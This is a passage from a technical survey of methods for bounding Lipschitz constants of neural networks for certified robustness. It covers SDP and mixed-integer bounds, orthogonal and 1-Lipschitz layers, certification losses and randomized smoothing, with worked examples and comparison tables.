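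x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The slope becomes σ₁ + σ₂, so SeqLip returns 2, but the true constant is 1 because no input turns both units on at once. SeqLip accounts for misalignment between layers, but it still includes combinations of active ReLUs that no input can produce.

### How large the overestimate is

Measuring the looseness also requires a lower bound on L. The size of the gradient at any input gives one, but the steepest point is hard to find. Gradient ascent doesn't help with ReLU networks, because the steepness is constant within each linear region and the search has no direction to follow. Scaman and Virmaux used a grid search for networks with two inputs. For convolutional networks trained on MNIST, they used simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local maximum.

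The two-input networks have 20 units per layer. The SeqLip values for the MNIST networks come from the greedy version.

| Network | Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Lower bound | Product / lower | SeqLip / lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Two inputs | 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 19 | 10 |
| Two inputs | 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 | 20 |
| Two inputs | 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 | 144 |
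| MNIST, convolutional | 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 5 | 790 | 335 | 22.2 | 36 | 15 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 | 278 | 83 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 10 | 4,500,000 | 820,000 | 107.8 | 42,000 | 7,600 |

With two inputs, the grid search comes very close to the true constant, so the ratios in the upper half of the table closely match the true looseness of the bounds. Between 4 and 10 layers, the constant grows by a factor of 2.6 and the product bound by a factor of about 580, so nearly all the growth of the bound is added looseness.

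The MNIST ratios are less certain, because annealing probably misses the steepest points. On the ten-layer network with two inputs, annealing gave only 5.77, a third of the grid-search value. But even if the MNIST lower bound of 107.8 were ten times too small, the product bound would still be more than 4,000 times too large. Tsuzuku and colleagues searched for large gradients in a small convolutional network and obtained a ratio of 39.9, which is close to the 36 for five layers here, though the architectures differ.

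For AlexNet, AutoLip gives a bound of 36.2 million and greedy SeqLip gives an estimate of 5.45 million. Szegedy and colleagues obtained about 790,000 with different weights. Scaman and Virmaux thought the AutoLip bound was probably well above the true constant, but they left open how far above and had no lower bound for AlexNet.

### LipSDP: bounding all layers together

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP, which bounds all the layers jointly instead of multiplying separate results. It uses one fact about the activation function: a line through any two points on its graph has a slope between 0 and 1. If a ReLU's input changes by Δz and its output by Δa, this means

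Δa · (Δz − Δa) ≥ 0.

For a network with one hidden layer, W_2 ReLU(W_1x + b_1) + b_2, the argument has four steps:

1. Take two inputs that differ by Δx. The inputs to the hidden units differ by Δz = W_1Δx, their outputs by Δa, and the scores by W_2Δa. The network has a constant of at most √ρ if ‖W_2Δa‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² for all such pairs.
2. Choose a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 for each hidden unit. By the slope constraint, 2 Σ tᵢ Δaᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δaᵢ) is never negative for changes that the network can produce.
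3. Suppose ‖W_2Δa‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² plus this sum is at most 0 for every Δx and Δa. Dropping a non-negative sum can't make the expression larger, so the inequality in step 1 holds.
4. The whole expression is quadratic in Δx and Δa. With T as the diagonal matrix of the weights tᵢ, it is never positive exactly when the matrix

 [ −ρI  W_1ᵀT ]
 [ TW_1  W_2ᵀW_2 − 2T ]

 is negative semidefinite, which means that it has no positive eigenvalue.

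The matrix depends linearly on ρ and T, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex problem for which solvers find the global optimum. For deeper networks, LipSDP stacks the changes in all the hidden layers into one larger matrix.

The method is exact for |x|. Let x be the change in the input, and a and b the changes in the two hidden outputs. With both weights and ρ equal to 1, the expression in step 3 is

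(a + b)² − x² + 2a(x − a) + 2b(−x − b) = −(a − b − x)².

This is never positive, so the constant is at most 1.

However, LipSDP cannot give a bound below 2 for the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Its proof covers every activation function with slopes between 0 and 1, including the identity, and with the identity the network computes x − (−x) = 2x. For the same reason, LipSDP's bound for any ReLU network is at least ‖W_K ⋯ W_1‖, the spectral norm of the product of the weight matrices.

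Fazlyab and colleagues treat ‖W_K ⋯ W_1‖ as a lower bound on the true constant, and they conclude from their results on MNIST networks with five hidden layers that the true constants are very close to it. But this norm is a lower bound on L only if the maximisation that defines L can reach it, for example because some input turns on all the ReLUs at once. In the example above, the norm is 2 but the true constant is 1. A LipSDP result near this norm is close to the best that slope constraints alone can prove, but the true constant may be smaller. LipSDP also gave tighter bounds than SeqLip on the same MNIST networks, and this comparison doesn't depend on whether the norm is a lower bound.

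### What LipSDP costs

LipSDP-Neuron has one weight per hidden unit, as in the derivation above. LipSDP-Layer has one weight per layer, which makes it faster but looser. A third variant couples pairs of units, but counterexamples have since shown that it is invalid. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) keeps T diagonal to avoid these counterexamples.

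Fazlyab and colleagues measured these times, in seconds, on a nine-core processor with 16 GB of memory:

| Network | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, 500 units | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 1 hidden layer, 1,000 units | 27.9 | 17.9 |
| 1 hidden layer, 3,000 units | 735 | 473 |
| 50 hidden layers of 100 units, split | 87 | 26 |
| 500 hidden layers of 100 units, split | 708 | 216 |

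Making a single layer six times as wide multiplies LipSDP-Neuron's running time by about 140, not far from the cubic growth that ul Abdeen and colleagues give for the semidefinite step in their own method. A convolutional layer with 32 channels on a full-size CIFAR-10 image has 32,768 units, about 11 times as many as the widest layer in the table. With cubic growth, that layer alone would take about 11 days on the same machine, if it had enough memory.

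Bounding the 500-layer network, which has 50,000 hidden units, took only 12 minutes because Fazlyab and colleagues split it into five-layer pieces, bounded each piece and multiplied the results. LipSDP accounts for how the layers align within a piece, but multiplying the bounds ignores how they align where two pieces meet, just as the product bound does.

Later work tries to avoid that loss. In LipSDP's large matrix, each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so most entries are zero. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this pattern to replace the constraint on the large matrix with an equivalent set of smaller ones. The resulting method, Chordal-LipSDP, is as accurate as LipSDP, and its speed advantage grows with network depth. Very wide layers still require a lot of computation, because each smaller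 constraint has to contain whole layers.

Other researchers rewrite the problem so that simpler iterative algorithms can solve it. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews both approaches and concludes that methods based on LipSDP still scale much worse than the product bound.

To make training under a Lipschitz constraint feasible on larger networks, ul Abdeen and colleagues split the constraint completely, into a separate condition for each layer. They show that the best value for each layer is then the square of its spectral norm, so taking square roots and multiplying gives the product bound again. The coupling between layers makes the semidefinite program's bound tighter, but it also makes the program computationally demanding.

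### Deleting neurons that cannot change

All the bounds so far are global. Near a single image, many ReLUs stay either on or off, so a local bound can be tighter.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, use the ReLUs that stay off. For an image x and a radius ε, their method works as follows:

1. Compute a lower and an upper limit for the input of every ReLU over the whole ball of radius ε around x. Interval arithmetic, which carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer, does this cheaply.
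2. If a ReLU's upper limit is at most 0, its output is 0 throughout the ball. Delete the row of weights that feeds it and the column of the next matrix that reads it.
3. Multiply the spectral norms of the reduced matrices.

The result never exceeds the ordinary product bound, because removing a row or column cannot increase a spectral norm. Adding a row z to a matrix A gives a matrix whose squared singular values are the eigenvalues of AᵀA + zᵀz, and adding zᵀz to AᵀA cannot lower its largest eigenvalue.

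If the input to the earlier network x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is within 0.5 of 1, the second unit's input lies between −1.5 and −0.5, so the unit stays off. Deleting it leaves two matrices, each with the single entry 1, and the bound is 1, which is exact. SeqLip and LipSDP both give 2 for this network. If the input is instead within 0.5 of 0.3, either unit may be on, so neither can be deleted and the bound returns to 2.

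As in Hein and Andriushchenko's certificate, the certified radius cannot exceed the radius ε of the ball. The method also requires a separate calculation for every image. On a CIFAR-10 network, the power method took an average of 137 iterations to converge for one of the layers. Huang and colleagues save time by skipping images that the global bound already certifies and images for which an attack succeeds, which left 13.8% of the test set for this network.

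For ordinarily trained networks, the improvement is far too small to give useful certificates. A standard CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers has a product bound of about 1.5 billion, and deleting inactive units lowers it to about 480 million. Certifying a radius of 36/255 would require a margin of about 96 million. The certified accuracy at this radius is 0%, although the network classifies about a third of the images correctly under a PGD attack.

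The method helps more when it is also used during training. Huang and colleagues add a learnable upper limit to each ReLU, so that a unit can also become constant by reaching its maximum, and a penalty that encourages constant units. With these changes, they could remove more than 45% of rows and columns. They tested the bound on the same eight-layer architecture, starting from BCP, an existing training method that uses a global Lipschitz bound. Applying the local bound to a finished BCP network raised its certified accuracy from 51.3% to 51.8%. Training with the local bound from the start gave 54.3%.

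### Exact constants for small networks

Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, computes the exact local Lipschitz constant of a single-output ReLU network in the maximum norm or the 1-norm. It expresses the gradient calculation as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

Each ReLU gets a variable a that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Linear inequalities tie a to the sign of the unit's input. Computing the gradient requires multiplying some number y by a. If y is known to lie between l and u, the product w = y·a satisfies

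l·a ≤ w ≤ u·a and y − u(1 − a) ≤ w ≤ y − l(1 − a).

The first pair of inequalities forces w to be 0 when a = 0, and the second pair forces w to equal y when a = 1. The solver then searches for the largest gradient over all inputs in the chosen region. Unlike SeqLip, it considers only on/off patterns that are consistent with some input in the region. A unit whose input is exactly 0 may count as either on or off.

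ReLUs have no derivative at 0, which complicates the calculation. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x and has slope 1 everywhere. The software library PyTorch sets the derivative of a ReLU at 0 to 0, so it computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. An algorithm that used this value would get the wrong Lipschitz constant. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such errors cannot occur if the boundaries at which the ReLUs switch intersect in a generic way, which is true for almost every choice of weights and biases. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, is an exception because both units switch at x = 0. LipMIP could treat both as on there and return 2. If the second unit switched at x = −0.1 instead, the two would never be on together, and LipMIP would return the true constant, 1.

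LipMIP takes exponential time in the worst case, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) say in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* that it can handle networks with up to tens of neurons. Jordan and Dimakis did not expect it to scale to state-of-the-art image classifiers, and recommended using it to measure the error of faster methods.

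Semidefinite programs can sometimes show that a local bound is exact. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) describe ReLUs more accurately than slope constraints do, and use the program's dual to test whether the resulting bound equals the true local constant. The programs are intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so Ebihara and colleagues first construct a smaller network that has the same outputs as the original near the chosen input.

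### Propagating bounds through the gradient

Shi and colleagues compute an upper bound instead of an exact value so that they can handle larger networks. The CROWN family of verifiers uses linear bound propagation to bound a network's scores. Shi and colleagues adapt this technique to bound the entries of J(x) over a small region around an image.

The calculation follows the gradient backwards through the layers. At each ReLU it multiplies an entry j of the gradient by the unit's slope. If the unit stays on throughout the region, j is unchanged, and if it stays off, the result is 0. If the unit can switch, the result is at most max(j, 0). When j itself can be anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, this maximum is at most

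u(j − l)/(u − l),

the straight line that joins its values at l and u. A similar line bounds the result from below. Because the bounds are linear in j, the calculation can carry them through the remaining layers and keep track of how the entries depend on one another. RecurJac, an earlier method, replaces some of these lines with fixed intervals and so loses that information. Shi and colleagues show that it is a looser special case of theirs.

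If time allows, the program can tighten the bounds by splitting into cases, as complete verifiers do. The bounds were comparable to those of exact methods on tiny networks and tighter than earlier approximate bounds on larger ones. The method also ran on convolutional networks that previous local methods could not handle. All these constants are for the maximum norm.

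## Networks built so that the bound is close

The product bound is loose for an ordinarily trained network because the direction that one layer stretches most rarely lines up with the direction that the next layer stretches most. An orthogonal matrix, a square matrix W with WᵀW = I, avoids this problem because all its singular values are 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so its spectral norm is 1, which equals the product of the individual spectral norms. The product bound is therefore exact for any number of orthogonal linear layers.

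Training can also tighten the bound without making the layers exactly orthogonal. Ordinary training ignores the bound, so large singular values can stay in the weights even where they add nothing to the network's actual slope. If the loss includes the bound, gradient descent can shrink these values with little reduction in the margins. This would explain why the margin training of Tsuzuku and colleagues reduced the overestimate from a factor of 39.9 to 1.42. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) cite a related result by Leino and colleagues, that a global bound has the same potential for certification as a local one once the network has been trained with it.

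Brau and colleagues sort the methods by whether they impose the constraint in the loss, in the formula for the weights, or in the optimiser's update.

### A penalty on the weights

Cisse and colleagues introduced Parseval networks in 2017. For each weight matrix W, they add to the loss the penalty

R(W) = (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖_F²,

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and β sets the strength. The penalty is zero exactly when the columns of W have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.

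When β and the step size are both 1/2, one gradient step on the penalty alone replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), which changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. Repeated steps take a singular value of 0.5 to 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and then 0.999. Brau and colleagues point out that this is a known algorithm for finding an orthogonal matrix, and that it converges if all the singular values start between 0 and 1.

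During training, however, the classification loss also changes the weights. Suppose it keeps raising one singular value, s, with a slope of 0.1. With β = 1/2, the penalty's slope is s(s² − 1), and the two balance at s ≈ 1.047. If ten layers each have this spectral norm, the product of their norms is about 1.58, so a certificate that assumed a constant of 1 would give radii 58% too large. Repeating the penalty step to convergence after every weight update would remove the error, but this takes too long, so in practice programs run only a few steps. A valid certificate must therefore use the actual spectral norms of the trained network. The penalty's convergence guarantee also does not hold for convolutions.

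### Formulas that always give a 1-Lipschitz layer

A parameterization computes a weight matrix with spectral norm at most 1 from any matrix θ, so gradient descent can update θ without constraints. The simplest formula divides θ by its spectral norm, which sets the largest singular value to 1 but can leave the others much smaller.

The Cayley transform makes all of them equal to 1. Let A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A, and therefore zᵀAz = 0 for every vector z. The weight matrix is

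W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

It preserves length for the following reasons:

1. For any z, ‖(I + A)z‖² = ‖z‖² + 2zᵀAz + ‖Az‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖Az‖². This is positive unless z = 0, so I + A has an inverse.
2. In the same way, ‖(I − A)z‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖Az‖².
3. Write the input x as (I + A)z. Then Wx = (I − A)z, which has the same length as x.

For 2 × 2 matrices, A contains a single free number a, and W is a rotation by an angle of 2·arctan(a). If a = 1, the angle is 90 degrees. The formula gives every rotation except the one by 180 degrees, which would require an infinite a. It gives no reflections, so it does not cover every orthogonal matrix.

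Trockman and Kolter applied the Cayley transform to convolutions in 2021. If the edges of the image wrap around, a convolution with c channels acts on each spatial frequency separately, through a c × c matrix of complex numbers. The Fourier transform preserves length up to a fixed factor, so the convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when each matrix has spectral norm at most 1. The method applies the Cayley transform to each matrix. An image of 32 × 32 pixels has 1,024 frequencies, and training must invert their matrices at every step. After training, a program can store the results, but each layer still needs a Fourier transform and its inverse for every image.

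The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) of Prach and Lampert avoids matrix inversion. It uses

W = θD^(−1/2),

where D is a diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. In the matrix D − θᵀθ, each diagonal entry equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and a symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalue. Hence ‖θv‖² ≤ vᵀDv for every v, and setting v = D^(−1/2)x gives ‖Wx‖ ≤ ‖x‖.

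If the columns of θ are perpendicular, AOL only rescales them to length 1. Otherwise it can shrink vectors in some directions. For columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), D has the entries 2 and 3, and W has singular values 1 and 0.41, so its spectral norm is exactly 1, but it shortens vectors along the weaker direction by 59%.

SLL, by Araujo and colleagues, uses the same D in a layer that includes the activation function:

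x − 2θD⁻¹ ReLU(θᵀx + b).

Its proof relies on the slope constraint from LipSDP. If the input changes by Δx, the inputs to the ReLUs change by Δz = θᵀΔx and their outputs by Δa. Expanding the square and using θᵀθ ≤ D shows that the squared length of the output change is at most

‖Δx‖² − 4 Σ Δaᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δaᵢ)/Dᵢ.

Every term in the sum is non-negative, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz. CPL, an earlier design of the same form, divides by the squared spectral norm of θ instead of by D. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) use the matrix exponential of A, which is orthogonal, and approximate it with a truncated series.

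### Updates that stay orthogonal

All these formulas add work to each training step, because the program must evaluate them and differentiate through them. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, store the orthogonal matrix itself and update it so that it remains orthogonal. Let X be the current matrix and G the gradient of the loss with respect to X. Subtracting a multiple of G would generally destroy orthogonality, so an update with step size η works as follows:

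1. Compute XᵀG and keep only its skew-symmetric part, S = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2. This discards the part of the gradient that would change lengths.
2. Replace X with X · exp(−ηS). The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so the new X is orthogonal too.

LipNeXt combines this update with the Adam optimiser. Computing a matrix exponential exactly is slow, but large networks need small steps, so A = −ηS is small and a few terms of the power series suffice. If the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2. For larger norms it adds one or two terms, and from 1 upwards it computes the full exponential.

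The short series is not exactly orthogonal. For a skew-symmetric A,

(I + A + A²/2)ᵀ(I + A + A²/2) = I + A⁴/4,

so below the 0.05 threshold each step stretches vectors by at most about two parts in ten million. The error never shortens vectors, though, so it accumulates, and after 10,000 steps it could approach 0.2%. At the end of each epoch, one pass through the training data, the optimiser therefore replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix. If X = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, this matrix is UVᵀ. The updates cost at most five extra matrix multiplications each.

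The optimiser works on square matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent that acts directly on convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore uses no convolutions. To combine information from neighbouring pixels, it shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of the four directions, and leaves the rest in place. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. The shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves length exactly.

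A theorem in the paper explains the choice of shifts. A single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it shifts the image and perhaps reverses its sign. For a row of pixels, this follows because a length-preserving linear map sends single-pixel inputs at different positions to perpendicular outputs, which here are shifted copies of the kernel. If the kernel had two or more non-zero entries, we could shift a copy until its first non-zero entry lined up with the last non-zero entry of the original. The two copies would overlap only there, so they could not be perpendicular.

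This argument requires an image large enough that the copies do not also overlap by wrapping around the edge. For a 3 × 3 kernel, 5 × 5 pixels is enough. The published theorem omits this condition and is false without it. For example, on a 3 × 3 image, a kernel with 7/9 in one position and −2/9 in the other eight also preserves length.

Each LipNeXt block adds a learned position signal to its input X, multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts them, and multiplies by Rᵀ. The shift keeps R and Rᵀ from cancelling, so R determines which combinations of channels move. The block then applies another orthogonal matrix and an activation function. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained such networks with up to two billion parameters.

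### Activations that preserve length

Orthogonal layers alone do not make the bound tight, because a ReLU that is off blocks its part of the signal. In the earlier network |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), one unit is always off, and the product bound is 2 although the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Anil, Lucas and Grosse showed in 2019 that ReLU networks with norm-constrained weights cannot represent the absolute value while preserving the length of the gradient.

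They proposed GroupSort, which divides the units of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two it is called MaxMin, and it replaces a pair (a, b) with (max(a, b), min(a, b)). At any given input, sorting only rearranges the values, so it loses nothing. MaxMin represents the absolute value with layers of spectral norm 1:

1. The first layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2).
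2. MaxMin turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. The last layer has weights (1/√2, −1/√2) and returns |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

The product bound is now 1, which is exact.

LipNeXt uses a related activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Its slopes are all 1 or −1, so it also preserves gradient length. If it took the absolute value of only half the channels, it would be equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation, because max(a, b) and min(a, b) depend only on a + b and |a − b|.

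In a network of orthogonal layers and MaxMin activations, the matrix J(x) near any input is a product of orthogonal matrices and rearrangements. The gradient of the score difference F_y − F_j therefore has length ‖w_y − w_j‖ at almost every input, where w_y and w_j are the two classes' rows in the last layer. This also holds if some layers reduce the number of units, as long as their rows are perpendicular and have length 1. The computed bound, the global constant and the local constant are then equal, which removes two of the three factors of looseness.

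The remaining factor can still be large, because the gradient can change direction between the image and the boundary. For example, suppose the score difference is g(x) = max(x₁, x₂), which a MaxMin unit computes. Its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. At the point (1, 1), g is 1 and so is the certified radius. But the nearest boundary point is (0, 0), at distance √2, because both coordinates must fall to 0. With d coordinates instead of two, the true radius at (1, …, 1) is √d times the certified one.

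### Why residual blocks loosen the bound

Very deep networks usually consist of residual blocks x + g(x). AutoLip bounds the Lipschitz constant of each block by 1 + Lip(g), where Lip(g) is the Lipschitz constant of g. If Lip(g) = 1, each block multiplies the bound by 2, so ten blocks have a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

This bound is exact only if the change in g(x) is as large as possible and points in the same direction as the change in x. Hu, Zou and colleagues consider this unlikely, because random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular. If the two changes are equally long and perpendicular, their sum is √2 times as long as either one, rather than twice as long. Over ten blocks the change then grows by a factor of 32, so the bound of 1,024 is 32 times too large. Dividing each block's output by 2 would make the bound 1, but the signal would then shrink by a factor of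 32.

The LiResNet architecture makes the residual branch linear. Each block computes x + Conv(x), and the activation comes after the addition. The block is therefore equivalent to a single convolution, whose kernel is that of Conv with 1 added to the central weight connecting each channel to itself. The power method can estimate the block's spectral norm directly. If Conv(x) = −x/2, the block outputs x/2 and has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, while the usual residual bound would be 1.5.

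An ordinary convolution can represent everything that a LiResNet block of the same size can, but the added x helps gradients pass through many layers during training. In experiments on CIFAR-100, LiResNet's certified accuracy rose with depth, while three designs based on orthogonal convolutions did not improve with extra layers. SLL, by contrast, keeps the activation inside its residual branch and avoids a loose bound by bounding x and the branch together.

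Attention layers, the main component of transformers, multiply the input by quantities that depend on the input, so their slope has no upper limit. Hu, Zou and colleagues tried several Lipschitz replacements for attention, but none matched LiResNet's certified robustness.

### Losses that enlarge the radius

A small Lipschitz constant is of little use if the margins are tiny. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers near the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz classifier has a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34 under the √2 formula.

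An image is certified at radius ε when its margin M exceeds √2·L·ε. The hinge loss penalises any shortfall:

max(0, √2·L·ε − M).

Here M is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so it is negative if the prediction is wrong. For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the required margin is 0.2. Once an image reaches it, the hinge loss no longer increases its margin.

The temperature-scaled cross-entropy loss has a gradual transition instead. It subtracts an offset m, typically √2·L·ε, from the correct class's score, divides all the scores by a temperature t, applies the ordinary cross-entropy loss and multiplies the result by t. With two classes it equals

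t · log(1 + exp((m − M)/t)),

which approaches the hinge loss as t approaches 0. Suppose m = 0.2 and an image already has a margin of 0.5. At t = 0.05 the slope of the loss with respect to the margin is only 0.0025 in size, but at t = 1 it is 0.43, so training continues to enlarge the margin. A higher temperature raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. An ordinary network can change the effective temperature itself by scaling up its weights, which a 1-Lipschitz network cannot do.

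GloRo, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, adds an artificial class that stands for "not certified". If y is the predicted class, the score of the artificial class is

F_⊥(x) = max over j ≠ y of (F_j(x) + ε·K_yj),

where K_yj is the pairwise bound ‖w_y − w_j‖ · L_sub from the Lipschitz certificate. This is the highest score that any rival could reach relative to y within distance ε. The prediction is certified exactly when F_y is larger. For scores of 3 and 2.5, a pairwise bound of 4 and ε = 36/255, the artificial class scores 2.5 + 0.565 = 3.065 and wins, so the image gets no certificate. Training applies cross-entropy to all the classes, including the artificial one. It can lower the loss by increasing the margin or by reducing K_yj, so GloRo needs no separate constraint on each layer.

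The artificial class depends on only one rival at a time. With many classes, pushing one rival down can bring another to the top. In the first 100 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, Hu, Zou and colleagues found that the runner-up changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of the training images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Their EMMA loss handicaps the correct class against every rival at once:

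−log( exp(F_y) / Σᵢ exp(Fᵢ + εᵢ·K_yi) ).

For each rival i, let κᵢ = (F_y − Fᵢ)/K_yi, the radius currently certified against that rival. EMMA sets εᵢ to κᵢ, clipped to [0, ε]. The term for y has no handicap.

Suppose again that all pairwise bounds are 4 and ε = 36/255. A rival that trails by 0.3 has κ = 0.075, which is below ε, so its handicap is 0.3 and it ties with y. The prediction y is already certified against a rival that trails by 1, so that rival gets the full handicap of 0.565 and still trails by 0.435. Gradient descent treats εᵢ as constant but can still lower K_yi. The handicap grows as the network improves, so the network isn't trained for the full radius from the start.

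Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, identify a different problem. The cross-entropy loss expects scores on a fixed scale, but reducing the Lipschitz constant compresses them, which can leave images too close to the boundary. For two classes with a single score f and labels y = ±1, their calibrated loss applies the logistic function to

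(f(x)/K − yε)/w.

Here f(x)/K is the certified radius with a sign that indicates the predicted class, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect. The width w depends on ε and a chosen probability p, which controls how strongly the loss penalises points within the margin. For ε = 0.15 and p = 0.001, w is about 0.022. On an artificial dataset of two interleaved half-moons, this loss certified every training point at the largest radius the data allow, while GloRo did not.

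### How tight the constants become

Losch and colleagues also measured how close the computed Lipschitz constants are to the true ones. Starting from 4,000 pairs of training images, they used gradient-based search to adjust both images in each pair and maximise the change in a score difference per unit of distance. The largest value found is a lower bound on the true constant. They define tightness as this lower bound divided by the computed upper bound, so the true tightness is at least the reported figure.

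| Method | Control of the constant | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | through the loss | 70–71% | – | 47–53% |
| Calibrated loss, similar networks | through the loss | 78–80% | – | 64–73% |
| CPL | by construction | 78% | 74% | – |
| SOC | by construction | 86% | 85% | 81–85% |
| SLL | by construction | 88% | 81% | – |

A tightness of 88% means the bound is at most 1.14 times the true Lipschitz constant, and 47% means at most 2.1 times. The SLL network has 85 layers, so its bound loosens by less than 0.2% per layer on average. For comparison, Scaman and Virmaux's ordinarily trained ten-layer MNIST network had a product bound 42,000 times the measured lower bound on its Lipschitz constant.

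Layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction mostly give tighter bounds than controlling the Lipschitz constant through the loss, but the calibrated loss narrows the difference. A bound can be tight even when the constant is large. One CIFAR-10 network trained with the calibrated loss had a constant of 709 and a tightness of 78%, because its score differences had grown along with the constant.

These percentages compare the computed bound with the global constant. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) compared the bound with the local constant within a distance of 0.15, which they estimated by gradient ascent. They trained each network on images with added Gaussian noise of a given standard deviation.

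| Network | Training noise | Local estimate | Product bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 0 | 22 | 37 | 1.7 |
| LiResNet | 0.12 | 11 | 13 | 1.2 |
| LiResNet | 0.25 | 7.9 | 9 | 1.1 |
| LiResNet | 0.50 | 4.8 | 6 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-110 | 0 | 235 | 2.34 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁸ |
| ResNet-110 | 0.50 | 19 | 9.71 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁸ |

Gradient ascent may miss the steepest points, so the true ratios of the bound to the local constant may be smaller. Using the exact local constant would enlarge LiResNet's certified radii by a factor of at most about 1.7. Training with noise reduced ResNet-110's estimated local constant from 235 to 19, but its product bound remained useless.

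### Smoothing as Lipschitz control

Randomized smoothing gives a known Lipschitz constant without restricting the network's layers. Let p_j(x) be the probability that the network predicts class j when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every value of the image x, and let Φ be the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Then the transformed score Φ⁻¹(p_j(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz for any base network.

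The transformed score is steepest when the base network predicts class j everywhere on one side of a flat boundary and nowhere on the other. If x is at signed distance s from that boundary, its noisy copy falls on the class j side with probability Φ(s/σ). The transformed score is then s/σ, whose slope is exactly 1/σ.

The difference between two transformed scores has a constant of at most 2/σ. Putting this into the pairwise certificate gives

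certified radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most likely classes. This is the formula that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

No formula gives these probabilities for a neural network, so a program must estimate them by sampling. To limit the risk of a false certificate, it replaces p_A with a lower confidence limit and p_B with an upper one, which caps the radius. If all of 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label and the permitted risk is 0.001, the lower limit for p_A is 0.99931 and the radius is about 3.2σ. Ten times as many samples raise the cap only to 3.8σ. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of network evaluations per image, and that most studies therefore test at most 1,000 images.

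The confidence limits widen as the number of classes grows. The standard correction divides the permitted risk by the number of classes, so a total risk of 0.001 over 1,000 classes leaves one millionth per class. Delattre and colleagues use a first batch of 100 samples to merge the unlikely classes into one group, which typically leaves three to five groups. They compute the confidence limits from a separate batch. Each limit is tighter for the same total risk.

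They also examined slack that would remain even with unlimited samples. The constant 1/σ allows for a base network that jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary. A network that outputs class probabilities and has Lipschitz constant L needs a distance of at least 1/L to rise from 0 to 1, so its smoothed output is less steep. At a smoothed probability of 1/2, their theorem replaces 1/σ with

L · (2Φ(1/(2Lσ)) − 1) / φ(0),

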